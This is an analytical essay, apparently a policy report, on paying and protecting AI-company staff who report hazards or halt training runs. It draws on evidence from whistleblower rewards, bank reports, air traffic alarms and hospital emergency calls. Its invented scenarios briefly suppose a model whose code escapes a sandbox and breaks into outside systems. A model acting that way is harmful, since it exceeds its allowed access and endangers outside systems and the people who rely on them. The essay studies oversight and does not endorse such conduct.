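Stenberg ended the payments to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports. curl still accepts reports but doesn't pay for them. In spring 2026 he wrote that the junk had largely been replaced by a large number of reports, many of them good and most written with AI's help. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, and evidence from one project isn't enough to separate the two causes.

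False reports are a bigger risk in a channel open to the public than in one limited to an AI company's staff. The company knows who its staff are, and an engineer who sent the security team 50 invented hazards would soon be held to account. But staff have better writing tools than the people who reported bugs to curl for bounties had, and a payment for each confirmed hazard could tempt them to submit every oddity a model can find and leave the checking to someone else.

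### A reward scheme for AI

Beri and Baker want governments to set up a whistleblower office for the AI industry, with rewards like the SEC's. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, by Wu (2025), which they call more theoretical than their own. To learn what motivates whistleblowers, they randomly sampled 30 cases since 1970 from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each one.

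At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. At least ten also had a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the cases provide little evidence about what rewards do. At least 12 of the 30 doubted that anybody would act on their report. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider.

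Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small, biased towards famous cases, and limited to whistleblowers who eventually succeeded. It therefore can't be used to judge how common false reports are, because it excludes people who lied and got nowhere and people who were sincere but mistaken. Fame may also partly explain the high share of moral motives, since journalists and campaigners prefer to celebrate people with good motives, although Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case.

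They argue that the number of false tips hardly matters compared with how often they succeed, so an office that rejects nearly all of them will do little harm to companies that obey the law. This is right about deterrence and fits the table on the skipped safety test, but it doesn't address the cost of reading the tips. For that, they recommend more staff than the SEC has, though curl's experience makes it hard to be sure that any fixed number would be enough.

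They also suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the fine than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the fine is very large, because an AI researcher may give up a very lucrative career. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But they read Givati as showing that the best reward rises with the whistleblower's personal cost, whereas his own summary says it can rise or fall as that cost increases. A very high personal cost could be a reason to reduce that cost through protection and anonymity, which they also recommend.

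They say the reward must be smaller than the fine, whatever the percentage. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine, collect the larger reward and split the profit. They would also consider excluding people such as auditors, who already have good reasons to find wrongdoing.

### Thirty percent of nothing

A whistleblower promised a percentage of a fine gets nothing if the agency collects no fine. This happens even at the SEC, which in fiscal 2025 recognised a whistleblower who had substantially advanced an investigation and saved its staff a lot of time, but paid her nothing because it had collected no money in the case. Rewards also depend on how actively an agency enforces the law. By Legal 500's count, the headline penalties and repayments in SEC cases fell from $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026. A person who reports this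 year cannot know how actively the agency will be enforcing the law when it decides her case.

In AI the difficulty is more basic, because many hazards break no law that carries a fine, and the laws and bills on AI whistleblowers mostly offer protection rather than a share of any fine. The engineer who saw data leaving the sandbox may have found something worth $500 million to prevent, but a 30% share pays her nothing if there is no fine. She would also get nothing from a $1 million fine under the SEC's rules, which require penalties above that amount. If a more generous scheme paid her 30% of that fine, and one real hazard in ten led to a fine, a correct report would earn her an expected $30,000.

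In the earlier example, lowering her private threshold to 1% without reducing her penalty for being wrong took a reward of nearly $5 million. With a 30% share of the fine, she would need the fine to be about $17 million if it is certain to follow, or $166 million if it follows one time in ten.

Timing is a worse problem than size, because the reward may encourage her to wait. If she reports the leak early and the company fixes it, there may be no damage and no penalty, and so no reward. Suppose the company would be fined $2 million for a faulty sandbox on Friday, but $50 million once the model's code has broken into other companies' systems. A 30% share of the first fine would be $600,000. Even if the authority punished her delay by giving her the minimum 10% of the second, she would receive $5 million. Under rules like the SEC's, waiting can pay whenever it more than triples the fine.

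Waiting to report is risky, since somebody else may report first. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but gave the SEC the same information only after its investigation was well under way. A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to pay him nothing. Few engineers would knowingly let a break-in happen for money. Slower, more ambiguous hazards are more worrying, because an employee can easily persuade herself that she is still collecting evidence.

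Large outside rewards may also draw reports away from the people best placed to stop the harm. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the outside reward at first makes employees more likely to report inside the company. Beyond some point, raising it further makes them less likely to, until internal reporting disappears. The first effect makes sense if a company that fears the regulator starts listening to its own staff, and the second if employees stop reporting to managers who don't pay for reports. Iwasaki treats the choice of reward as a tradeoff between internal reports, which prevent harm, and external ones, which deter it. Prevention matters far more when a training run is already going wrong.

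Percentage rewards suit AI offences that resemble financial fraud, where someone has already broken a clear rule and left records. Smuggling restricted chips is one example, and Beri and Baker suggest that tips could help the US agency that enforces export controls. A government could extend the approach to hazards by fining companies for skipping a required test or hiding a known fault, even if no damage followed. An employee could then earn a reward before anyone got hurt, provided the law required the right test.

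## Can people be paid to stop their own projects?

A whistleblower reward goes to someone who exposes another person's conduct. An engineer who halts her own team's run gives up benefits that a whistleblower may keep, such as the bonus or promotion for finishing the project. She probably knows more about the run than anyone else, so the company relies on warnings from the person who loses most by giving them. Her private threshold was calculated earlier on the assumption that she loses nothing from a correct halt, so it leaves out this loss.

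People often keep bad news to themselves even when little is at stake. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, players who could choose what to tell another player disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and those expectations were correct on average. If people stay silent because they calculate in this way, pay could change their behaviour. But some people persist because they cannot see, or will not admit, that their project is failing.

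### Throwing good money after bad

Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a colleague had already chosen. All then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

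Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, had mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. The effect probably exists in some settings, but it isn't safe to assume that every engineer who built a system will defend it.

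In a related experiment, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020, *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*) let people earn a lottery ticket by working. They then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better, but 23% kept the worse ticket. People's tendency to overvalue things they own explained only about a third of this effect.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested remedies on senior executives, who are closer than students to the people who make such decisions. The executives had to decide whether to stop a new product whose launch had failed, and they showed a strong bias towards carrying on. The researchers tried five decision aids:

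- Better information made little difference.
- Neither did asking executives to set their own stopping rule at launch.
- Committing them at launch to a predetermined rule worked much better.
- Bringing in a new person to make the decision worked marginally better still.

No remedy removed the bias completely. A self-made rule may fail because its author can make it lenient, though that is a guess.

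OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing serious alerts is a predetermined rule of this kind. A company could also give the decision to someone who did not design the run. But that person needs to know what the engineer knows, and the engineer may not share it with someone who is likely to cancel her project.

### What an early warning costs

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) analyse an unbiased manager who hides bad news because she earns more by doing so. She decides how hard to work and then privately learns how likely her project is to succeed. Her employer sees only the result, not her effort or what she has learned. The employer can offer her a bonus for success but cannot fine her for failure.

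In an invented example, a project earns the company $1 million if it succeeds and loses it $1 million if it fails. Partway through, the manager learns whether her project is good (80% likely to succeed), doubtful (40%) or bad (10%). The chances of it being good, doubtful or bad are 60%, 20% and 20% if she works hard, and 20%, 20% and 60% if she does not. She would want at least $56,000 for the extra work. The table gives the smallest bonuses that keep her honest and, except under the flat salary, get her to work hard.

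| Arrangement | Bonus for success | Payment for stopping | Average profit before bonuses | Average bonuses | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary, stop bad and doubtful projects | $0 | $0 | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Bonus, never stop | $200,000 | none | $160,000 | $116,000 | $44,000 |
| Bonus, stop bad projects only | $200,000 | $20,000 | $320,000 | $116,000 | $204,000 |
| Bonus, stop bad and doubtful projects | $350,000 | $140,000 | $360,000 | $224,000 | $136,000 |

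A manager with a bad project still has a 10% chance of the $200,000 bonus if she says nothing, which is worth $20,000 on average. The company must therefore pay her at least $20,000 to stop the project. She then earns less than a manager who succeeds but more than one who carries on and fails. Levitt and Snyder find that the best contracts can always rank pay in this order.

Paying managers to stop doubtful projects as well costs the company far more. A manager with a doubtful project has a 40% chance of earning the success bonus, so the payment for stopping has to rise to 40% of the bonus. But a manager who didn't work hard and ended up with a bad project can collect the same payment. This weakens the incentive to work hard, so the company has to raise the success bonus to $350,000. On average, stopping doubtful projects saves $40,000 in losses but adds $108,000 in bonuses. The company does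 better if it lets them run, even though each loses $200,000 on average.

An employer who wants early warnings may do best by promising not to cancel a project every time a manager gives one. This promise is hard to keep because once a manager admits that her project is doubtful, cancelling it looks sensible. A manager who expects that will describe a doubtful project as a good one. Levitt and Snyder suggest letting her make the decision herself. With a $200,000 bonus and slightly over $20,000 for stopping, she would stop a bad project and continue a doubtful one, as the company wants. They also mention moving a team off site, or having a boss who is too busy to interfere. If the company can't make a credible promise, it may prefer not to ask for warnings.

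A company can pay less for warnings when it can act on them without affecting the project. If a manager warns that her product may fail, the company could license a rival technology as a fallback and let her carry on. The final result still shows how well she worked, so the company doesn't have to pay her extra to be honest. Similarly, an AI company could let a run continue with an incident team on standby, but this would be a poor substitute for a halt if the damage would be quick or irreversible.

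*Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* (Simester and Zhang, 2010) uses the same conflict to explain why firms keep investing in products they should know few customers will want. A reward for success encourages managers to continue, and a reward for killing a product weakens the reward for success. The firm can either pay an even larger success bonus or accept some bad products. In the table, the larger bonus costs an extra $150,000 for every success.

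A manager on a flat salary gains nothing by hiding bad news, but she also has no financial reason to work hard. If failure in this example cost $2 million instead of $1 million, the flat salary would be the best of the four arrangements for the company. It would keep $80,000 on average, compared with $16,000 if it paid for success and stopped both bad and doubtful projects, and it would lose money under the other two. As failures become more expensive, honest warnings can become worth more than extra effort. An AI company that fears a serious accident might therefore do better by reducing its bonuses for finished runs than by adding a prize for stopping them.

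However, a company does not always bear the whole loss. If outsiders suffered half of that $2 million, the company would still lose only $1 million from a failure, so it would choose the $200,000 success bonus and keep running doubtful projects.

### Paying people to look for flaws

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the manager learns about her project without having to search for information. In practice, people choose what to look for. A tester at an AI company, for example, can spend the week confirming that a model works or trying to make it misbehave. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) models an employee who divides her time between seeking proof that a project will succeed and seeking proof that it will fail, and who earns a wage for as long as the search continues.

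If an employee earns less for finding a fatal flaw in her project than for carrying on, she puts off looking for one. She starts only when her employer is about to lose confidence and dismiss her, and then searches just enough to keep the project going. If the reward for finding a flaw is large, she may spend too much of her time looking for flaws. Kuvalekar and Ravi conclude that the employer should either pay nothing for bad news or pay the same for good and bad news.

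They also find that paying for bad news can make sense for projects that look promising at first but not for ones that look weak. The employer would have to pay the reward more often on weak projects and would have less profit to pay it from, even though those projects are the most likely to need stopping. The result suits ordinary research better than dangerous work, where a high chance of a flaw is a reason to look harder. The model also does not account for employees who invent flaws or sabotage the project, which would be a worry in any scheme that paid people for halts.

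### Letting people fail early

An employer can also penalize failure less, without paying for any particular decision to stop. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models an employee who can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one that will probably fail. To encourage her to try the new method, the employer should tolerate or even reward early failure, reward later success and offer some job security. Someone who fails first and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds first and then fails, and in some cases so should someone who fails twice.

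*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the idea with 379 people who ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The most profitable location was near a school, but it needed a different recipe and price, and people who moved there usually lost money before they got these right.

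| How the experimenters paid people | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| The same, but low early profits end the experiment | 45% |
| The same threat, with compensation if it ends early | 65% |

Participants explored most successfully when early losses didn't reduce their pay and later profits raised it. The threat of early termination removed most of that benefit, and compensation restored about half of what was lost. This agrees with the earlier calculation that reducing the penalty for a mistaken halt is much cheaper than rewarding correct halts. But the participants were deciding whether to try something new, not whether to give up something they had built. They also earned an average of only about $24 and saw their profits after every round.

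### What Merck and X say they did

Ederer and Manso mention that some pharmaceutical and advertising companies tolerate or reward failure. For example, Businessweek reported in 2007 that Peter Kim, head of research at the American drug company Merck, was promising stock options to scientists who gave up on losing projects. Options are a sensible form of payment because their value depends on the whole company rather than on one drug. The promise is evidence of what Merck wanted its scientists to do, but not of whether they stopped projects any sooner.

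Astro Teller, the head of X, Alphabet's lab for long-shot inventions, said in a 2016 TED talk that X had paid a bonus to every member of teams that ended their projects, including some teams of more than 30 people. He said people also received applause and promotions for ending projects. If that is accurate, X removed much of what employees stood to lose by stopping. The bonuses may not have caused the stops, though, because X takes on ideas that are likely to fail and would end many of them anyway.

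A proper test would compare similar teams with and without the bonus. It would record how soon each team stopped its projects and how often someone else later made an abandoned idea work. Without the second measure, a company could mistake quitting too early for good judgement.

### When a dangerous run makes money

All these schemes rely on a product's failure eventually becoming obvious, because the drug does not work or nobody buys the lemonade. But a dangerous training run may produce a model that sells well. Even if nothing goes wrong for years, the company cannot tell whether the run was safe or lucky. If the engineer stops the run, nobody may ever learn what would have happened.

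This undermines the payment for stopping. In the table, $20,000 was enough because it appealed only to managers whose projects were unlikely to earn the $200,000 bonus. Now suppose two training runs each have an 80% chance of commercial success. One has a flaw that could let the model break into outside systems, but probably not before the company pays its bonuses. Both engineers expect $160,000 if they carry on, so the company would have to offer the one with the dangerous run at least that much to stop. An engineer whose safe run had only a 40% chance of success would expect $80,000 from carrying on, so she could double her expected pay by falsely claiming to have found a hazard.

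The payment would therefore attract people with commercially weak runs, whether or not those runs are dangerous. To avoid this, the company would need someone to examine the evidence of the hazard itself, a step that managers of ordinary failing products can mostly skip. Company shares that gain value after a successful release have much the same effect as the $200,000 bonus, and they are harder to adjust for a single project.

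Levitt and Snyder remark that an airline could encourage its mechanics to report faults by sending them along on the flight. An AI company has no real equivalent, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

An AI company has an easier task than a drug company in one respect, because a halted training run can usually resume, whereas the employer in Levitt and Snyder's model cancels a project for good. If a week's pause would reduce an employee's expected bonus by $2,000 because her team would miss a deadline, the company can move the deadline by a week instead of offering her $160,000.

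## What do too many alarms and halts do to an organisation?

A payment for stopping could tempt an engineer whose run is going badly to invent a hazard, but most needless reports and halts probably have more innocent causes. People may act from honest caution, because even weak evidence of a terrible hazard can justify a halt. They may also report a hazard they don't much believe in, to avoid blame later. Some may use a safety claim strategically, to win an argument or delay a rival. A company needs to know which motive it is dealing with, because punishing false alarms might deter schemers but would also silence honest people.

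Automatic alerts in air traffic control show that many false alarms can arise without a bad motive, such as protecting one's career. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the alerts warning controllers of a conflict between aircraft at cruising height were a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 such alerts false, partly for technical reasons. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that even without faults, very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. Honest people who watch for rare hazards will have the same problem, and they are over-triggering only if their evidence falls below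 the halting threshold.

Evidence of strategic reporting is harder to get, because someone who halts a rival's run can always say she was worried. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider saw people make false reports to protect themselves from dismissal, but their experiment cannot show how often employees make them to delay someone else's project. AI companies offer the opportunity, since two teams may want the same chips and halting one team's run could free them for the other. A record of halting only other teams' runs is weak evidence of strategic reporting, because people may also see the flaws in a rival's work more clearly than the flaws in their own.

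The best evidence of defensive reporting comes from banks.

### When banks report everything

American banks must tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when a customer's behaviour looks like money laundering. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how large fines can then produce more reports and less information. The mechanism works like this:

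1. The bank screens a transfer and forms a rough idea of how suspicious it is. It is never certain.
2. It either files a short report or does not. The report cannot convey exactly how suspicious the bank was, and nobody can reconstruct that later.
3. Investigators look harder at transfers with a report, because those are more likely to be criminal.
4. If investigators find laundering that the bank did not report, the government fines the bank.
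5. Once the fine is large enough, even a tiny chance of paying it outweighs the cost of the paperwork, so the bank also reports transfers that look innocent.
6. Investigators can no longer tell which transfers worried the bank. A report on every transfer is as uninformative as no reports at all.

An invented example shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are money laundering. Screening costs $5 per transfer. It flags 90% of the laundering and 10% of the innocent transfers. Filing a report costs $50, and unreported laundering has a 10% chance of being discovered. Investigators have time to examine 500 transfers.

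| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports filed | Share of reports that are true | Laundering found in 500 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Does not bother to screen | 0 | – | 5 |
| $100,000 | Reports what the screening flags | 1,080 | 8.3% | 42 |
| $1 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | 5 |

A transfer that passes the screening still has about a 0.1% chance of being criminal. With a $100,000 fine, not reporting it costs the bank an expected $11, which is less than the $50 cost of a report. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $112, so the bank files a report. Under the largest fine, the bank has to write 10,000 reports, but no more criminals are caught than under the smallest.

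The model also implies that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. This is because a more worried government investigates more, so a bank that missed something is more likely to get caught. A smaller fine can then put the same pressure on the bank.

In a 2006 version of the paper, Takáts compares the theory with American figures. FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicious activity grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions seemed to be filing reports to keep regulators away, whether or not anything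 was suspicious.

The number of reports has since grown severalfold. Institutions of all kinds filed fewer than 700,000 in 2004, while FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million for fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. Banks, savings associations and credit unions, the group closest to the one Takáts followed, filed about 2.2 million in calendar 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). The accounting firm puts the total for all institutions at 4.1 million, and the different twelve-month periods can hardly explain the gap from FinCEN's figure. Ten institutions filed about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

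These figures fit the theory but don't prove it, since prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators turning to terrorism after 2001. A better test comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after the authorities inspected them. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure to report can therefore bring in useful reports as well as defensive ones, at least up to a point. The $100,000 fine in the table does better than the $5,000 one for the same reason.

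American reports also still have some value. FinCEN says about 12% of the criminal investigations the US tax authority opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing from a bank or other business, usually a suspicious activity report. In 89% of the cases the tax authority opened, somebody had filed at least one report of some kind about the main suspect. More than 90% of the users who answered a survey called the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that too few people replied for the results to be reliable.

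One probable reason is that nobody has to read all 4.8 million reports as they arrive. Investigators who already have a suspect can search for the name, and agencies ran about 64 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. Searching could also work for hazard reports at an AI company. A note about odd network traffic may look trivial when it is filed but become important months later, when someone investigating a leak finds it. A company has to deal with a halt at once, so it can tolerate far more needless reports than needless halts.

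### Who stops answering

False alarms can also make people ignore true ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described this as the cry-wolf effect in 1984, and hospital staff call it alarm fatigue.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

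Suppose 100 alarms go off and 25 are true. Someone who matches her response rate to the share of true alarms will answer 25, and if she cannot tell which are true, she will catch only about six real problems. If ignoring a true alarm does ten times as much harm as answering a false one, she should answer all 100. If it does only twice as much harm, she should answer none. In both cases, answering a random quarter does more harm on average than the best choice.

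The loss could be much greater in AI development, where hazards are rarer. In the earlier example of an alarm that was right 1.8% of the time, the company saved money by stopping for every alarm. If its staff responded only as often as the alarm was right, they would answer fewer than one alarm in 50 and miss almost all the real hazards. This is not a forecast, because Bliss and colleagues did not test an alarm nearly that unreliable, and their students did not face the consequences of a real accident.

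Ignoring alarms has some benefits. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a task resembling flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with fewer alerts and did the flying task better, presumably because they gave it the attention that the alerts had been taking up.

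Professionals at work may behave differently. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 conflict alerts at five control centres. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one or respond to it late. Their aircraft did not come too close to each other more often, either. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

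This last detail probably explains why the controllers did better than the students. A controller watches the aircraft on her own screen and can judge an alert against what she already knows, whereas the students knew little beyond how often the alarm had been right. But a comparison of five centres has little statistical power, and over half of these alerts were true, so the controllers' good record gives little reassurance about an alarm that is right once in 50 times.

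Someone who receives an alert from an AI company's monitor should therefore be able to see the logs behind it. The security specialist on call on Friday night has never worked with the training machines, so he is more like the students than the controllers. If he has already come in for three false alarms, he may decide whether to respond to the fourth based on the alarm's record, because he has no other way to judge it.

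### Hospitals that wanted more calls

A rise in alarms does not always mean there are too many. Some hospitals have tried hard to get their staff to raise more.

Patients on ordinary wards often deteriorate for hours before their hearts stop. A medical emergency team, usually including a doctor and a nurse skilled in critical care, can come to the bedside earlier if someone calls it. The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and 11 to carry on as usual. Staff could call the team when a patient's breathing, pulse or blood pressure crossed a set limit, or simply because they were seriously worried. The results over six months were:

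| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | With emergency teams |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Patients with any of these three outcomes | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls nearly tripled, but none of the differences in outcomes was large enough to rule out chance. Staff still made far fewer calls than the hospitals' own rules required, calling the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. The outcomes therefore don't show that the extra calls were needless.

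The trial may also have been too small to detect a worthwhile benefit. If the difference in the last row were real, about ten extra calls would have prevented one cardiac arrest, unexpected death or emergency admission to intensive care. Most people would accept nine wasted visits for that. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports fewer deaths among surgical patients at a hospital where staff called the team 49 times per 1,000 patients, more than five times the rate in the trial. That hospital had spent 12 months preparing its staff, compared with four in MERIT. The study covered only one hospital and had no random assignment, so other improvements could explain the result.

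AI companies could copy the trial hospitals' practice of writing down when staff should call. This let the researchers later count the patients for whom staff should have called but didn't. A company with written criteria for pausing a run could search its logs for occasions that met them and find some of its missed halts, but without such criteria it would notice only the needless halts.

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, borrowed its system directly from Toyota. Its executives watched a Japanese worker stop the assembly line and wanted their nurses to be able to do the same. Their main worry was that mistakes in medicine are so common "that we would never get the line started again", as senior vice president Cathie Furman put it in Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*.

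They began by limiting the new patient safety alerts to significant events. This restriction caused delays. The person reporting an event and the executive responsible for it often disagreed about whether it was significant, and they spent so long arguing that they neglected the problem itself. In February 2005 the hospital dropped the test and accepted every concern about a patient's safety, sorted into three grades:

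- Red alerts cover anything life-threatening or seriously harmful, and make up about 1% of the total.
- Orange alerts are less severe but often involve several departments. They make up about 8%.
- Yellow alerts, the remaining 91%, include broken lifts and an out-of-date tuna sandwich.

Staff were still reluctant to use it. Some said that nothing had happened when they had reported problems before, that colleagues would shun them, or that reporting took too long. One incident did a lot to reduce this reluctance. A nurse noticed that a cancer patient had not had two tests required before chemotherapy, and the doctor told her to start the treatment anyway. She phoned the head of cancer services, who told the doctor that the nurse was right. When the doctor rang the nurse and abused her, the head of cancer services called an alert about him, and the hospital suspended him while it investigated.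 Executives thanked the nurse personally.

Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that the hospital averaged 879 alerts a month by the end of 2014 and wanted 1,000. If the three grades kept their early proportions, about nine of the monthly alerts were red, 70 orange and 800 yellow. The feared paralysis did not happen, probably because minor complaints, such as those about food, do not stop operations.

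Professional liability claims against the hospital also fell by 74% between 2005 and 2015. That is encouraging, but the figure comes from the hospital's own institute, which has an interest in the system's reputation. Without a comparison with similar hospitals, we also can't tell whether claims would have fallen anyway. The monthly count is better evidence that staff will report when executives respond well than that reporting made patients safer.

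### Which remedies have a test behind them

Virginia Mason has graded its alarms for years, which has let the hospital take in hundreds of reports a month without treating each as an emergency. Grading also prevents much of the harm that defensive reporting does. In Takáts's model, reports lose their value because they all look alike. If banks could mark a report "probably nothing", investigators could sort reports by grade. But grades help only if people use them honestly. If a company punishes someone for marking a real hazard yellow, its staff will soon mark everything red.

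Sending a skilled person quickly is the most rigorously tested approach, since MERIT was in effect a trial of rapid response. It showed that staff call more often when a team will come, but did not settle whether patients benefit. Toyota's cord and OpenAI's 30-minute rule rely on the same idea. Quick triage particularly suits people who raise concerns out of honest caution, because they can act on weak evidence without committing the company to a long stoppage. It may also thwart strategic halts, provided whoever checks the evidence has nothing to gain from the delay.

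The main evidence for telling people what became of their reports is what staff say. Virginia Mason's employees complained that earlier reports had led nowhere, and later asked for a way to track them. The hospital added one in August 2015, too late to have contributed to the record alert numbers or the fall in claims. Feedback takes little effort and might also teach people which reports are useful, but Virginia Mason's results are not evidence that it does.

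Charging for reports is only a proposal in Takáts's paper. In the banking example, a $100 fee would raise the cost of each report to $150. That is more than the $112 a bank expects to lose by not reporting a transfer that passed the screening, so the bank would go back to reporting only flagged transfers, even with a $1 million fine. The fee would still work if the government returned the money to the industry as a whole. Takáts also suggests smaller fines, or a period free of fines for banks that report well.

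These proposals would make sense for AI companies if a government fined them heavily for every hazard they failed to report, and the companies responded as the banks did. Applying the proposals to the companies' own staff would be a mistake, because a bank loses nothing by reporting an innocent customer, whereas a needless halt already hurts the engineer on Friday night more than a missed one does. Charging her for false alarms would widen that gap.

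## What does an AI lab employee gain or lose by reporting a hazard?

The Friday night example used an invented figure of $50,000 for what a needless halt cost the engineer. That is probably too low for many people at leading AI companies. These companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) only after she has stayed for a set time. An employee who loses her job loses any unvested shares. Suppose the engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and a 5% risk of dismissal if she raises an alarm that proves wrong. Her expected loss from a false alarm is then $100,000 instead of $50,000, which raises her private threshold from 83% to 91%.

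If the company might also dismiss her for a warning that proves right, she would never have a financial reason to report a hazard. At the same 5% risk of dismissal, she would lose $100,000 on average by reporting, to avoid an accident that would cost her $10,000.

Her shares can also give her a reason to speak. If an accident would cut their value by 10%, silence could cost her another $200,000. Her threshold then falls to about 32%, as long as the company dismisses people only for mistaken warnings. But she may hope to sell before an accident happens, and a public warning could lower the share price. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list on the stock market within a year, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

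Employees also promise to keep company information secret, and a report detailed enough to act on may break that promise. An engineer can tell a journalist that AI frightens her without revealing any secrets, but nobody can act on a warning that vague. Describing a faulty sandbox could help somebody fix it, but may also reveal a trade secret.

### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in spring 2024 that he had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly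 once AI approached human-level ability.

After the press reported the terms, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreement. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore seems to have cost him nothing, but he could not have known that at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but a threat to take $2 million can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it.

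In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report crimes and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to promise:

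- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no threats to vested pay
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can criticise the company publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last promise would be the hardest to apply, because a company and its employee will often disagree about whether a channel has failed. Six of the letter's 13 signatories stayed anonymous, including all those who still worked at OpenAI.

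The next month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and ask its permission before talking to the authorities.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

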